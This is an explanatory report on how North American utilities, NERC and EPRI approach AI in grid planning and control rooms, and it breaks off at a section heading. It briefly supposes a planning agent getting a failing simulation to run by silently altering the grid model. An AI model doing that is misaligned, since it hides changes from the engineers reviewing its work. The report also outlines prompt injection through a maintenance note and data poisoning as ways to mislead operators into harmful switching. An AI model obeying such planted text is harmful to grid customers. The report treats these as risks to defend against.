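# How electric utilities and EPRI approach AI in grid operations and control

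## What does running a power grid involve, and where could AI enter it?

A power grid is the network of power plants, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that delivers electricity to customers. The companies that run North America's grids have adopted artificial intelligence quickly for forecasting, engineering studies and paperwork, but slowly for anything that acts on live equipment. This is largely because an engineer may have weeks to find the error in a study, whereas a wrong action on the live grid can black out a city within minutes. Much of the companies' shared research comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that utilities largely fund. In March 2025, EPRI launched the Open Power AI Consortium to build and test AI for the industry.

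### Why the grid must stay in balance

Batteries and reservoirs hold some energy in reserve, but wires store no electricity, so at every instant the sources feeding the grid must together supply what customers draw, plus losses. If they supply too little, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its standard value, 60 hertz in North America; too much supply raises the frequency. Voltage also has to stay within a narrow band. Generators disconnect automatically to avoid damage when frequency or voltage strays too far, but during a shortage each disconnection makes the shortage worse.

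Failures also spread through the lines. Electricity divides among all the paths open to it, so when one line drops out, its flow moves at once to the others. If that overloads them, protective devices may switch them off too, and the flow moves again. Engineers call this a cascade. On April 28, 2025, a cascade of generator disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, traced it to many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. According to the website Digital Substation, the cascade lasted about 90 seconds and cut off 25,638 megawatts of demand in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, the whole load of both countries.

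The main defense is the N-1 criterion, which requires operators to run the system so that it survives the loss of any single line, transformer or generator. After such a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state in which it could survive the next one. FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which writes North America's reliability standards, explain this requirement in their 2012 report on a 2011 blackout in the Southwest.

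### Who runs it, and with what software

Utilities own lines and substations, and many also own power plants. Grid operators such as CAISO in California, ERCOT in Texas, PJM and MISO run regional systems and their wholesale markets, mostly using lines that utilities own. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, divides the work by function. A balancing authority matches generation to demand in its area. A transmission operator runs the lines in its area and may take corrective action on them. A reliability coordinator monitors a much wider region and can order the other two to act. One company often holds several of these roles. In 2011, for example, the utility Arizona Public Service was both balancing authority and transmission operator for its territory. NERC enforces its standards but does not run the grid, and EPRI has no authority over any of these organizations. EPRI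 (2026) describes its transmission program as collaborative research for line owners and system operators.

The control room's central software is the energy management system. The United States has roughly 140 transmission control centers, including backups, which receive data from several hundred thousand substations every few seconds, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain et al., 2024). One part of the software collects these measurements and sends commands back to the equipment. Another, the state estimator, fills gaps in the measurements and calculates load and generation at every location. Contingency analysis then uses these results to simulate losing one element at a time and compute what would overload. Alarms alert the operator when a value crosses a limit.

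Engineers usually calculate the limits with one model of the network, and the control room checks them against another, more detailed one (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, 2021). The two models evolved separately and can give conflicting results.

### One line, from the planning study to the relay

The Hassayampa–North Gila line carries power at 500 kilovolts from Arizona toward San Diego. On September 8, 2011, its loss set off a blackout affecting about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California. The line had also tripped that July without causing cascading outages. FERC and NERC reconstructed the events of September 8 in enough detail to show where someone could have stopped the blackout.

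Transmission planners work a year or more ahead, and planning coordinators fit their plans together. Within the final year, engineers run seasonal studies and then narrower ones as the day approaches. The transmission operator uses these studies to set operating limits, such as the most power a line may carry if the grid is to survive its sudden loss. There are months to find a mistake made at this stage, but in this case nobody did. The line's limit was about 1,800 megawatts, but the studies had neglected a 92-kilovolt network belonging to the Imperial Irrigation District, a small utility in the desert east of San Diego. The network ran electrically in parallel with the line, but its voltage was below the usual threshold for bulk equipment. On the day, the line was carrying about 1,400 megawatts. The investigators' simulations showed that losing the line could overload that network even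 when the line was well inside its limit.

Next, an owner that wants to take equipment out of service for maintenance requests the outage in advance, and engineers study its effect up to 45 days ahead. The transmission operator coordinates the work with the reliability coordinator and lowers limits if necessary. Correcting an error at this stage requires little more than rescheduling the work. Utilities had scheduled several such outages for that September, including those of two 230-kilovolt lines near San Diego. The job on Hassayampa–North Gila was unplanned, so engineers did not study it in this way. Shortly before 2 p.m., a protection system had bypassed a bank of capacitors, which raise the amount of power a line can carry, and Arizona Public Service sent a technician to isolate them.

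Transmission operators and the reliability coordinator are responsible for the day-ahead check, and they have some hours to schedule extra generation. Imperial recognized in its next-day plan that losing two transformers at its Coachella Valley substation would overload a third, at Ramon. It planned to start gas turbines afterward, but they needed about ten minutes, and on the day the third transformer lasted only four minutes. The plan also relied on outdated studies, and Imperial had found no link in its studies between its transformers and the Arizona line.

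In real time, the control room operator on shift makes the decision. NERC standards require an assessment of the system at least every 30 minutes. Forty-four minutes before the line failed, Imperial's contingency analysis showed that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would overload the other enough for its relay to disconnect it. The operator could have reduced the load on both transformers, but the display was not in view and its alarm made no sound.

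Meanwhile the control room in Arizona was working through a switching order, the written sequence of steps for isolating equipment. The operator read steps 6 to 16 aloud, and the technician at the substation repeated each one. That procedure gives two people several minutes to catch an error before anyone touches a switch. The technician completed step 6 but wrote the time on the line for step 8. After some conversations about another part of the job, he resumed at step 9. He had skipped step 8, which would have routed the current around the capacitors, so the switch he opened was still carrying load and an electric arc formed.

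At 15:27:39 the arc joined two of the line's three conductors. Protective relays, the devices that detect faults and open circuit breakers, disconnected the line in 43 milliseconds. Nobody approved the disconnection, because there was no time to. Engineers had decided what would trigger it long before, when they chose the relay's settings.

The flow then shifted onto Imperial's network. Both Coachella Valley transformers tripped within 40 seconds, and the Ramon transformer tripped about four minutes later. CAISO believed it had half an hour, so it called on a small power plant that needed 20 minutes to start. The reliability coordinator issued no orders because Arizona Public Service had told it the line would be back within minutes. San Diego lost power 11 minutes after the first trip.

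The time for catching a mistake shrinks from months in planning to nothing in live operation. This favors using AI in planning, but the 2011 case shows that planning errors can also affect the live grid. No later check caught the incomplete studies, and the operators who relied on them had no time to discover what the planners had missed. Errors in a planning study written by an AI tool can reach the grid in the same way if the engineer reviewing the study doesn't find them.

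### Automation that already runs without approval

Relays are the fastest of the automatic systems. Automatic generation control is slower and works all day: every few seconds it adjusts the output of selected power plants. Its input is a single number, the area control error, which in simplified form is

ACE = (actual net exports − scheduled net exports) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

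Exports are measured in megawatts and frequency in hertz. B is a negative constant for each area, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. If B is −50, exports are on schedule and frequency falls from 60 to 59.98 hertz, the error is −10 megawatts. The program then raises generation to bring the error back toward zero.

A third kind of automation, the remedial action scheme, disconnects lines, generators or customers when particular conditions arise. A related scheme cut San Diego off from the north in 2011 after the current on five lines stayed above 8,000 amps.

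All of these follow rules that people wrote. An engineer can feed a relay a test current and check when it trips, or simulate a scheme against a list of failures. Companies don't always run these tests. FERC and NERC found that no affected company, including the owner, had studied how the San Diego scheme would affect the wider grid. Imperial meant the Ramon relay to trip at 120% of the transformer's normal rating, but it was set at 207%. Fixed rules can be wrong, but an investigator can find the wrong number and correct it.

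### Learned models and what makes them different

A program builds a learned model by adjusting thousands or billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs fit example data. Usually no single number corresponds to a rule that an engineer could read. Engineers test the model by running it on many cases and counting errors, and the results are most informative about conditions like those tested. Grid data are poorly suited to this training and testing because, as Cassiadoro and colleagues note, they come mostly from normal operation, with very few of the large disturbances that matter most, and the network's layout keeps changing. In relaying, where the fixed rule is strongest, IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report from an engineering society's relay committee, lists a neural network for detecting hard-to-see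 faults among "emerging applications".

Forecasting is the oldest and easiest use of AI in grid operations. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems* places short-term demand forecasting with neural networks among the first uses of machine learning in the field. Wind and solar forecasts came later; a system from Google's DeepMind predicted wind output 36 hours ahead. A forecasting model turns weather data and past measurements into numerical predictions, which can be checked against the next day's meter readings. Grid operators hold generation in reserve to cover forecast errors, with or without AI.

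Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from huge collections of text and produce text or computer code. They can give fluent answers that are false, and utilities often can't catch the error by checking a meter reading. They are also much easier to adopt than earlier machine learning. Choi and colleagues explain that those projects required utilities to label data and hire specialists, which put many of them off, whereas a generative model comes already trained and needs only some adaptation.

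An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. EPRI has a prototype agent that drafts the scope of a planning study for an engineer's approval, runs the simulations and writes the report. The reviewer has to check the agent's earlier steps as well as the final text, because a wrong assumption in the first simulation carries through to the report.

Other models learn to control the grid through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated grid, receives a score for each result and gradually favors the actions that score well. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has developed emergency grid controls this way.

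### NERC's three modes of use

NERC classifies AI in real-time operations by its role, as decision support, co-pilot or active control, because the same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on how its output is used.

In decision support, AI supplies information and a person acts on it. A major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, and EPRI has built an assistant that lets a control room operator ask about them in plain English. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning in a similar role, giving recommendations to operators at critical moments.

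A co-pilot works as a partner to the operator. For example, a tool from Pacific Northwest helps operators identify suitable corrective actions when the failure of an element threatens the grid. The result depends on both the software and the person, since even a good operator can be misled by a poor suggestion, and one who distrusts the tool will gain little from its good suggestions.

Active control means AI has the power to make decisions or operate equipment. Cassiadoro and colleagues cite a Siemens product, Active Network Management, which automatically adjusts a network when, for example, a solar park starts producing power. They list it as a use of AI, though such a product may also contain a good deal of conventional rule-based control.

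NERC's definition of active control covers systems with or without a person's final approval, so adding an approval button does not by itself make such a system a co-pilot. How useful that approval is depends largely on how long the person has. Imperial's operators had less than 40 seconds between the loss of the Arizona line and the loss of their first transformer. In that time, an operator could approve the software's proposal but could hardly check it.

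## What is EPRI building with utilities, and what have its tests found?

All the AI tools that EPRI presented at a public webinar in March 2026 help people study or understand the grid, and none operates equipment. EPRI develops these tools in its research programs. It also leads the Open Power AI Consortium, a much wider group in which utilities and technology companies are meant to share models, data and experience.

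### The Open Power AI Consortium

EPRI launched the consortium on March 20, 2025, at a developer conference run by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Utilities and vendors were already building specialized AI tools, mostly without coordination, and an EPRI spokesperson told Latitude Media that the field was "still very much the Wild West". According to the American Public Power Association, the founding members included Duke Energy, Southern Company, Constellation, Exelon, the Tennessee Valley Authority and the grid operator MISO, along with foreign companies such as France's RTE and Korea's KEPCO. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle also joined, as did Articul8, which makes AI models for businesses.

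The consortium aims to produce open AI models and datasets for the power sector, provide a "sandbox" where members can test applications away from live systems, and help utilities deploy the ones that work. According to EPRI's *Work Groups*, one team gathers data and develops a language model, a second catalogs possible applications and sets up the sandbox, and a third collects lessons from companies that already use AI at scale.

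When the effort launched, EPRI's chief executive, Arshad Mansoor, said that AI could revolutionize the sector over the next decade by improving reliability, equipment performance and energy management (AIwire, 2025). Jeremy Renshaw, who directs EPRI's AI work, told the trade magazine POWER that the industry had long worked in silos and has particular needs in reliability, safety and regulation. The uses that excited him included maintenance based on the condition of equipment instead of a calendar. He also imagined co-pilots that would bring control room operators the data they need and suggest solutions faster.

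Members have more practical reasons to join. EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Benefits and Expectations* describes how a utility can try one or two applications while its peers try others, so that no company bears all the risk. Startups can meet customers and investors, and large technology companies get a chance to sell computing and hosting. In return, EPRI asks members to advocate for data sharing, using anonymized or synthetic data if necessary, and asks those with large computers to contribute capacity for training models. A member can also do very little, since EPRI estimates that following a work group's webcasts takes about five hours a year.

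Membership figures therefore reflect interest more than work done. In May 2025, EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Kickoff* (2025) listed 60 confirmed members and 75 requests in process. By June 2026, the consortium had more than 250 member organizations, according to Bolo AI (2026), a startup announcing its own entry. These included over 120 utilities and energy companies and over 130 technology providers, so vendors may slightly outnumber their potential customers.

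Progress on the applications is harder to see. Renshaw told Latitude Media at the launch that EPRI had collected over 50 ideas and would start with five to ten. *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025) reports that the list had grown to 260 by the fall and that EPRI was asking utilities to rank the ideas so that joint development could begin in January 2026. Tuohy, who works on grid operations at EPRI, described the state of AI in the industry as "good ideas but generally low level of maturity and adoption". In August 2026 EPRI still listed setting up the sandbox among the work group's tasks. The consortium's most substantial public product so far is a benchmark that tests how much general language models know about the power sector.

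### What became of the power-sector language model

EPRI announced at the launch that it had developed a first set of language models for the power sector with NVIDIA and Articul8. NVIDIA said that the developers had used hundreds of its H100 processors and EPRI's proprietary engineering data, and that it expected to offer early access soon. Renshaw called the result an "early 'alpha' model" that was still in training.

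EPRI had still not presented a finished model in the summer of 2026. In July, it asked readers of *The Power Sector’s AI Benchmarking Hub* to "stay tuned" for the model and treated a comparison with general-purpose models as future work. In August, its work group was still developing open and proprietary versions. Some members may have had early access, but EPRI has not shown publicly that the model outperforms a general-purpose one. At the kickoff meeting, it illustrated the expected advantage with a chart labeled "theoretical performance".

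Renshaw argued for the model because a general one might misinterpret terms like "islanding", when part of a grid runs separately from the rest, or "black start", when operators restart a grid without outside power. This is probably no longer the best argument, because general models can now handle a good deal of the industry's vocabulary. They still lack the contents of EPRI's research library and of a utility's own files, but a company can supply those when someone asks a question, without training a new model. EPRI is building an assistant that does this, EPRI.AI, and now expects that the largest gains may come from combining general models with utility data, tools and guardrails. Its two best-documented grid tools, Raphson and aLLarMa, already work this way.

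### EPRI's picture of control room work

EPRI bases its plans for the control room on a simple account of what operators do. Kelly (2024), in *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3*, a study for Australia's national science agency, divided this work into three modes. In sense-making, operators monitor data, notice that something is wrong and diagnose the cause. In decision-making, they choose a course of action, using experience and tools such as forecasts and simulations. In "action making", they switch equipment, change generation or phone someone, and then watch the response.

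Kelly found the greatest strain in sense-making. Control rooms receive more data every year, but the number of operators stays about the same and experienced ones are leaving. Much of the data arrives as terse messages, such as "ALPHA STATION LINE BETA 500 KV OVERLOAD 105 MVA LIMIT 100MVA". During a disturbance, an operator has to work out which event in a long list of these messages caused the others.

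*Control Center of the Future* (Singhvi, 2025) sets out EPRI's current vision, which keeps a human in the loop and uses "safe, validated" AI for sense-making and decision support. Singhvi's diagram shows manual control actions under action-taking. What EPRI has built fits this vision, although the boundary between helping someone understand and helping them decide has started to move.

### Raphson: from an approved scope to a finished study

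Raphson, the prototype agent for planning studies described in the previous section, grew out of an earlier prototype that McGuinness (2025) showed to the consortium in July 2025 in *EPRI's AI Planning Assistant*. At that point, EPRI still planned to add safety and trust systems. By March 2026, it had made the auditing of decisions one of the tool's key objectives.

An engineer starts a study by describing an objective in a web browser. Raphson turns it into a scope of work. Once the engineer approves the scope, the program creates AI agents, some of which specialize in areas such as contingency analysis or the protection of lines by relays. The agents collect information from local files, set up batches of simulations in standard engineering software and fix basic problems with the grid model. They then produce charts, spreadsheets and a report, which the engineer reviews and can send back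 with comments.

Language models tend to perform worse as the text they are working on grows, which makes long studies difficult. Raphson therefore stops each agent when its text reaches a set length and starts a new round with the same objective and the latest files. It also keeps a store of notes between rounds. Some notes record a user's preferences (an example in EPRI's slides is "Sean hates yellow in charts"), while others record facts about equipment or a method that worked. The program checks whether each new note contradicts or supports an old one.

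It is useful for the engineer to approve the scope because a mistake there undermines all the work that follows. The studies before the 2011 Southwest blackout had neglected a 92-kilovolt network, and an engineer reading a written scope might have noticed the gap. But approving the scope doesn't prevent later errors. If a simulation fails and an agent gets it to run by changing the grid model, the engineer has to find that change in the record. An error in the stored notes could be worse because it could affect many studies, and checking for contradictions won't reveal a mistake that the agents make consistently.

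Raphson is a planning tool, but some of its work could directly affect the live grid. EPRI says the protection agent's tasks include checking relay coordination and updating relay settings. The agent works with simulation software, so a person would still have to transfer a new setting to a real relay. Relays act without anyone's approval, so the engineer's review of the study may be the last time a person checks the setting.

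### aLLarMa: from a question to an answer

aLLarMa (the capitals spell LLM, for large language model) is meant for the control room itself. Kelly's Australian project built a forerunner and tried it on synthetic alarms, and EPRI now offers a public demonstration that anyone can test. The tool keeps alarms and network data together in a knowledge graph, a database that stores items such as substations, breakers and alarms along with the connections between them.

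The operator types a question in plain English, such as which alarms are "chattering" (switching on and off repeatedly). A language model translates the question into a database query. The database returns the matching records, and the language model rewrites them as a short explanation. The operator sees this explanation next to a table of results and a diagram of the network. Novices can choose longer explanations and experts shorter ones.

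Utilities can run the whole system on their own server or even a laptop, so sensitive data never reaches the internet. *aLLarMa* (Shah, Kelly and Tang) reports tests on a high-end desktop and a small 240-watt machine. But models that fit on such hardware are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. Singhvi described them as good but limited in capability.

Both tools leave a person in charge, but Raphson's user has days to question a report, while an aLLarMa user in the middle of a disturbance may have a minute or two. aLLarMa's answer is therefore useful only if checking it takes less time than reading the alarms. The tool also responds only when asked, so it would not have pointed out the warning that Imperial's operator missed in 2011.

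### Do the guardrails "eliminate hallucinations"?

EPRI stated in its March 2026 slides that aLLarMa keeps operational data separate from the language model and that the tool's guardrails "eliminate hallucinations". Singhvi had claimed less about four months earlier, when he listed hallucination among the tool's challenges and wrote that users need references and a way to verify the answers.

The design removes an important source of error, because a database returns only records it contains, while a language model answering from memory can invent an alarm. But aLLarMa still uses a language model for two tasks, and the model can make mistakes in both.

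Suppose an operator asks which breakers near a substation have opened in the last ten minutes, and the model writes a query that covers only the substation itself. The database will return an accurate but incomplete list, and the explanation will read as smoothly as a correct one. The table will omit the same breakers, so to catch the error the operator would have to read the query or already know what the answer should contain.

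Mistakes in the rewriting step are easier to catch because the operator can compare the text with the table. The model might, for example, leave out one of twelve alarms or present a guess about the cause as a fact. This step also limits how separate the data and the model can be, since the model has to read the results to explain them, even though it doesn't contain the database.

EPRI's claim to "eliminate" hallucinations may hold if a hallucination means only an invented record. It doesn't hold for wrong answers in general, which are what matter in a control room. Shah and colleagues measure the tool's performance and publish the raw logs behind every score. A utility would learn more from the error rates in these tests, especially for incomplete answers, than from EPRI's claim.

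The 2026 version added "basic suggested actions", which makes the claim even harder to defend. aLLarMa can look up alarms in a database, but it can't look up advice unless the advice comes from procedures that engineers wrote beforehand. EPRI's slides don't explain where the suggestions come from. The feature also moves aLLarMa from sense-making into decision-making and, in NERC's terms, from decision support toward a co-pilot. An operator under pressure may accept a suggestion too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

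### What the benchmark measured

In December 2025, EPRI published a test of how well language models answer questions about the power sector. Ninety-four experts wrote and reviewed its more than 2,100 questions, which cover 35 subject areas. The models first answered multiple-choice questions without web search, then with it. In the third phase, they answered a subset of the questions in their own words, according to the American Public Power Association. EPRI ran each model three times per phase to see how much the results varied.

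The percentages below come from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025). Questions for experienced engineers count double, and questions for specialists count triple.

| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Open-ended with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87 | 88 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 88 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 88 | 63 |
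| Grok 4 | 88 | 88 | 52 |

EPRI's *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025) summarized the findings with slightly different figures. Models scored 83 to 86% on multiple choice and about 27 points lower on open-ended questions, and the top models scored 46 to 71% on expert-level items. The report concluded that multiple-choice tests overstate how well a model will do in practice. This seems right, since recognizing a correct answer is easier than producing one. The size of the drop is less certain, because Grok 4 raised the average by losing 36 points while the other three models lost 21 to 25, and because the open-ended phase used only some of the questions. It is also hard to judge whether 71% is poor without knowing how engineers would score on the same items. E&E News' *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* nevertheless took the results to mean that control room staff needn't fear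 for their jobs yet.

Early results, which Tuohy presented that fall, varied widely by topic. On the hardest questions, the models averaged 82% in emergency operations, 66% in voltage management and 52% in outage coordination. They averaged only 48% on the easy emergency operations questions. There may have been few of these, or language models may struggle with some questions that experts find easy. If the second explanation is correct, an engineer can't assume that a model that answers a hard question correctly will also get the easy ones right.

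These scores are all out of date because the companies behind the four models have since released newer ones. EPRI keeps current results in an interactive chart on its benchmarking hub and adds models as it tests them. Its written summary in July 2026 no longer included percentages but described the same pattern: models did well on many standard questions and less well on expert-level and open-ended ones, and web search helped only slightly.

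### What a knowledge test says about the control room

If a model gets questions about voltage management wrong on a test like this, with no time pressure, nobody should rely on its advice during a voltage emergency. The test can also help a utility choose between products. In 2025, the best models that a company could run on its own computers scored about 81% on multiple choice, only a few points behind the top-scoring models.

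A high score means much less, because most control room questions are about the present state of a particular grid. Perfect knowledge of NERC's standards would not have revealed the wrong setting on Imperial's relay in 2011. The benchmark also leaves out the missing measurements and time pressure that operators deal with. Its scoring gives more weight to difficult questions but not to dangerous mistakes, so a wrong date in a regulation could lower a model's score as much as advice that would overload a line.

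The benchmark is also a poor predictor of how well a language model would work in aLLarMa, which needs one mainly to write correct queries and summarize the results. A model could do this well with modest knowledge of power engineering, and more knowledge wouldn't guarantee better results. Raphson depends more on engineering knowledge, but its agents must also stay accurate through a long series of steps, which the benchmark's short questions don't test.

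EPRI draws cautious conclusions from its own results. An article in EPRI Journal advises utilities to start with tasks such as drafting and summarizing, where errors are easy to detect and do little harm, and to treat the models' output as "decision support, not decisions". It recommends that engineers review any work that affects safety, reliability or compliance. Microsoft Copilot wrote the first draft of the article and an EPRI expert checked it, which is the kind of low-risk use the article recommends.

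EPRI plans to follow its question-and-answer tests with pilots at member utilities. The utilities would use AI assistants in operational work, and researchers would measure accuracy, trust and the effect on operations. In July 2026, EPRI still described these pilots as the next phase.

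## What do reliability organizations warn about in real-time operations?

EPRI plans to measure trust as well as accuracy in its pilots, and misplaced trust is a major concern for NERC. In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. It declined to say whether control rooms should use AI, because its survey and interviews had shown that some already did. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC wrote that this adoption could not be reversed and did not argue that it should be. NERC gave utilities questions to ask before they install a tool, and it held that the control room operator "should have the final input".

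NERC bases its argument on earlier technologies, many of which had problems when first introduced, usually because their developers had paid too little attention to how people would work with them. Such problems are tolerable in most businesses but not in a control room. NERC therefore objects to designs that treat "humans as hazards" and try to work around them.

### How a reviewer stops reviewing

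Automation bias can lead an operator to overlook evidence against a machine's suggestion. Suppose a tool recommends shifting power onto a neighboring line, but engineers lowered that line's limit this morning and noted the change in the shift log. An operator without the tool would probably check the log, but one who sees a confident recommendation on the screen may not, or may assume that the tool already accounts for the change.

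The bias can grow because the tool is usually right. After 200 good recommendations, an operator has learned that checking turns up nothing, and NERC warns that approval can become habitual button-pressing. The records will still show that a person approved every action. In Arizona in 2011, a technician skipped a switching step even though the procedure required him to repeat each step aloud, which demands more attention than pressing a button.

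Operators can also lose situational awareness, their sense of what the grid is doing and where it is heading. They build this awareness partly through their own work, such as comparing flows, phoning power plants, and noticing that a voltage has drifted since the start of the shift. NERC compares the problem to autopilot use in aviation. A pilot who has only been watching the autopilot may have to take over just when it can no longer control the plane, with little idea of how the trouble developed.

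The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber agency and seven partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may gradually lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The warning appears in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

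### When the tool itself is wrong

Machine learning models tend to do worst in rare events, when operators most want help. Their accuracy can also decline in ordinary conditions as the grid changes and new data stop resembling the training data, a problem CISA calls drift. New solar farms, for example, could cause drift without any change to the software.

NERC's white paper covers "narrow" AI, which works only in the domain it was trained on. A model that predicts solar output, for example, can't predict wind. NERC put generative tools such as GPT in the same category, but the definition fits a forecasting model better than a current language model, which will answer questions on almost anything. Its answers don't become obviously strange when a question falls outside what it can answer reliably, so the operator has to know those limits.

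Operators have a harder time judging an AI tool's output when the tool doesn't explain it. An operator with one minute to decide needs a reason they can check, such as which line would overload and by how much. Without one, the operator can only trust the tool or ignore it. Researchers are developing methods to explain AI decisions, but CISA considers it an open question whether these methods are good enough for operational technology.

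An attacker can also tamper with the tool by poisoning the data a model learns from or feeding it false measurements. Language models are also open to prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a maintenance note. Any of these attacks could lead an operator to open a circuit breaker on the tool's advice, even if the attacker has no access to the breaker. Human approval helps only if the operator checks the advice against a source that the attacker hasn't altered.

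### What gets past the reviewer

The effect of weaker checking is easy to calculate. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose a tool makes 500 recommendations and 1% of them, or five, are wrong. The average number of errors that get through is

500 × 0.01 × (1 − share of errors the reviewer catches)

| Share of errors caught | Errors that get through, on average | Chance that at least one gets through |
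|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 41% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 97% |

The last column assumes that the reviewer has the same chance of catching each of the five errors, independently of the others.

Five times as many errors reach the grid, even though the tool hasn't changed. To offset the operator's lapse, the developer would have to cut the tool's error rate from 1% to 0.2%. That might not be enough, because a more accurate tool also gives the operator less reason to check its output.

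Real errors would probably be correlated. All five might share one cause, occur during one storm, and reach the same tired operator. But many wrong recommendations would do little harm, because operators run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single element.

### Tired people make mistakes too

Supporters of AI can reply that control rooms already depend on tired operators with too much to read. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, lists data overload and operators' growing mental load among the problems AI could help with. ERCOT expects machine-learning recommendations to make operators' decisions faster and better informed.

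This reply is strong. An operator working alone who got 2% of those 500 decisions wrong would make ten errors, four times as many as would get through with the tool and a reviewer who catches only half of its errors. So it isn't enough for critics to show that some AI errors will get past the reviewer. The comparison needs a realistic error rate for operators without AI, measured in emergencies as well as on quiet days, and NERC's published case for AI doesn't include one.

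In *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024, NERC argued that AI could ease a shortage of skilled workers by letting less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. But inexperienced operators are the least likely to recognize a bad recommendation, so a utility that used AI this way would weaken the review that NERC's white paper relies on.

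The comments also go further than the white paper by including voltage control and protection settings that adapt automatically among the possible uses of AI. NERC called its list of operational uses preliminary and drew it partly from a 2016 slide presentation and AI-generated text, so the list is weak evidence that such uses are safe.

AI can reduce an operator's workload or add to it, depending on what the tool does. Grouping 1,000 alarms into three likely causes saves the operator reading, but a tool that produces 500 recommendations for approval adds work. NERC expects AI to free some of the operator's attention, unless the utility fills it again with distractions and switching between tasks. CISA adds that false alarms from AI can distract people and lead to further mistakes.

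The reply is most convincing for tools that direct an operator's attention. Such a tool could have pointed Imperial's operator to the warning that went unseen in 2011, and a false alarm would have required only a glance at a screen.

### NERC's remedies

NERC wants utilities to state a tool's operating limits, meaning the conditions in which it works and those in which nobody should rely on it. For example, a voltage tool might be valid only while the state estimator is working and no more than two major lines are out. Outside these limits, control or judgment should return to a person. CISA similarly asks companies to set thresholds at which a system falls back to conventional automation or manual operation.

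The success of a handover from an AI tool depends on the operator's readiness to take over. If the handover comes during a cascade, the operator gets the hardest part of the problem with the least time to understand it. The simulator training NERC recommends can help operators prepare for this. They can practice working without the tool, and instructors can insert wrong recommendations and count how many the operators accept. The utility could then replace the guesses in the table above with its own measurement of the share of errors caught.

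NERC also recommends version control, which means recording which version of a model is in use and keeping the previous one available. This is particularly important for a language model that a vendor can update, since an update may change its answers to questions the utility has already tested.

### What is mandatory

A utility can ignore the white paper without penalty. NERC's reliability standards are binding, but as of December 2026 none appears to mention AI. FERC describes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which cover the security of grid control systems, as results-based, meaning they specify no technology and leave each company to decide how to comply. The standards therefore neither approve nor forbid AI. If an operator follows a tool's advice and exceeds a limit, the company is still responsible.

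The CIP standards nevertheless restrict AI tools as they do other software. The requirements depend on whether a tool belongs to a system with high, medium or low impact on the grid. For example, a vendor who logs in remotely to a high- or medium-impact system must use multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code, while NERC only suggests this for low-impact systems. Most of the grid's operational technology is now low-impact or outside the standards, according to NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap (2026), so an AI tool at a small solar plant may face far fewer requirements than one in a major control center.

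Cloud hosting is a bigger obstacle, because the most capable language models usually run in a technology company's data centers. Two CIP requirements, requirement 1 of CIP-011 and requirement 6 of CIP-004, govern protected information about control systems that a utility keeps in the cloud, as Mejia explains in *Grid Transformation*. A utility can meet both and send such information to a cloud service. Earlier rules unintentionally prevented this until a revision took effect in January 2024, according to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*.

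Running a control system in the cloud is much harder. According to Energy Central, the CIP requirements were written on the assumption that all such systems would be on site, so a utility would have to prove that it controls machines owned by someone else. EPRI's aLLarMa avoids the problem by running on the utility's own hardware, but it has to use a weaker model. The requirements therefore influence which models a control room can use, even though they don't mention AI.

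NERC has been trying to fix this. Its drafting team spent the first part of 2025 trying to fit cloud services into the existing standards but found that too many would need changes, according to WECC's *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-party Cloud Services* (2026). In August 2025 the team switched to a separate "100-series" of standards, which Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes as a parallel and more flexible framework. In July 2026, the team was still collecting informal comments. Caution may be justified, since RTO Insider's *CIP-004* reports that FERC staff have called third-party cloud services an ongoing risk to grid security.

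### AI in the CIP Roadmap

NERC wrote the Roadmap to check whether its security standards were keeping up with new risks, and its assignment listed AI as an example. But none of the recommendations concerns AI directly. The most urgent are multi-factor authentication for remote access to low-impact systems, better protection for data that crosses public telecommunications networks, and higher priority for the cloud project.

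AI appears mainly as a target for attack. In the Roadmap's hypothetical scenario, poisoned data make an autonomous voltage system move transformer settings back and forth until the grid becomes unstable and some customers lose power. In NERC's July 2025 industry survey, attacks on AI tools ranked 18th of 21 risks, and supply chain attacks ranked first (Buchanan, 2026, *CIP Roadmap*). The ranking is only a rough guide because there were just 88 responses, the results were close, and 43 responses indicated fatigue with the number of risks.

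The Roadmap's low ranking of attacks on AI also doesn't measure the risk of honest mistakes. The Roadmap is about security, so it leaves out automation bias and operators' loss of awareness, which are the white paper's main concerns. NERC's advice describes these dangers, but neither publication proposes a binding rule about them.

### What the government guidance asks

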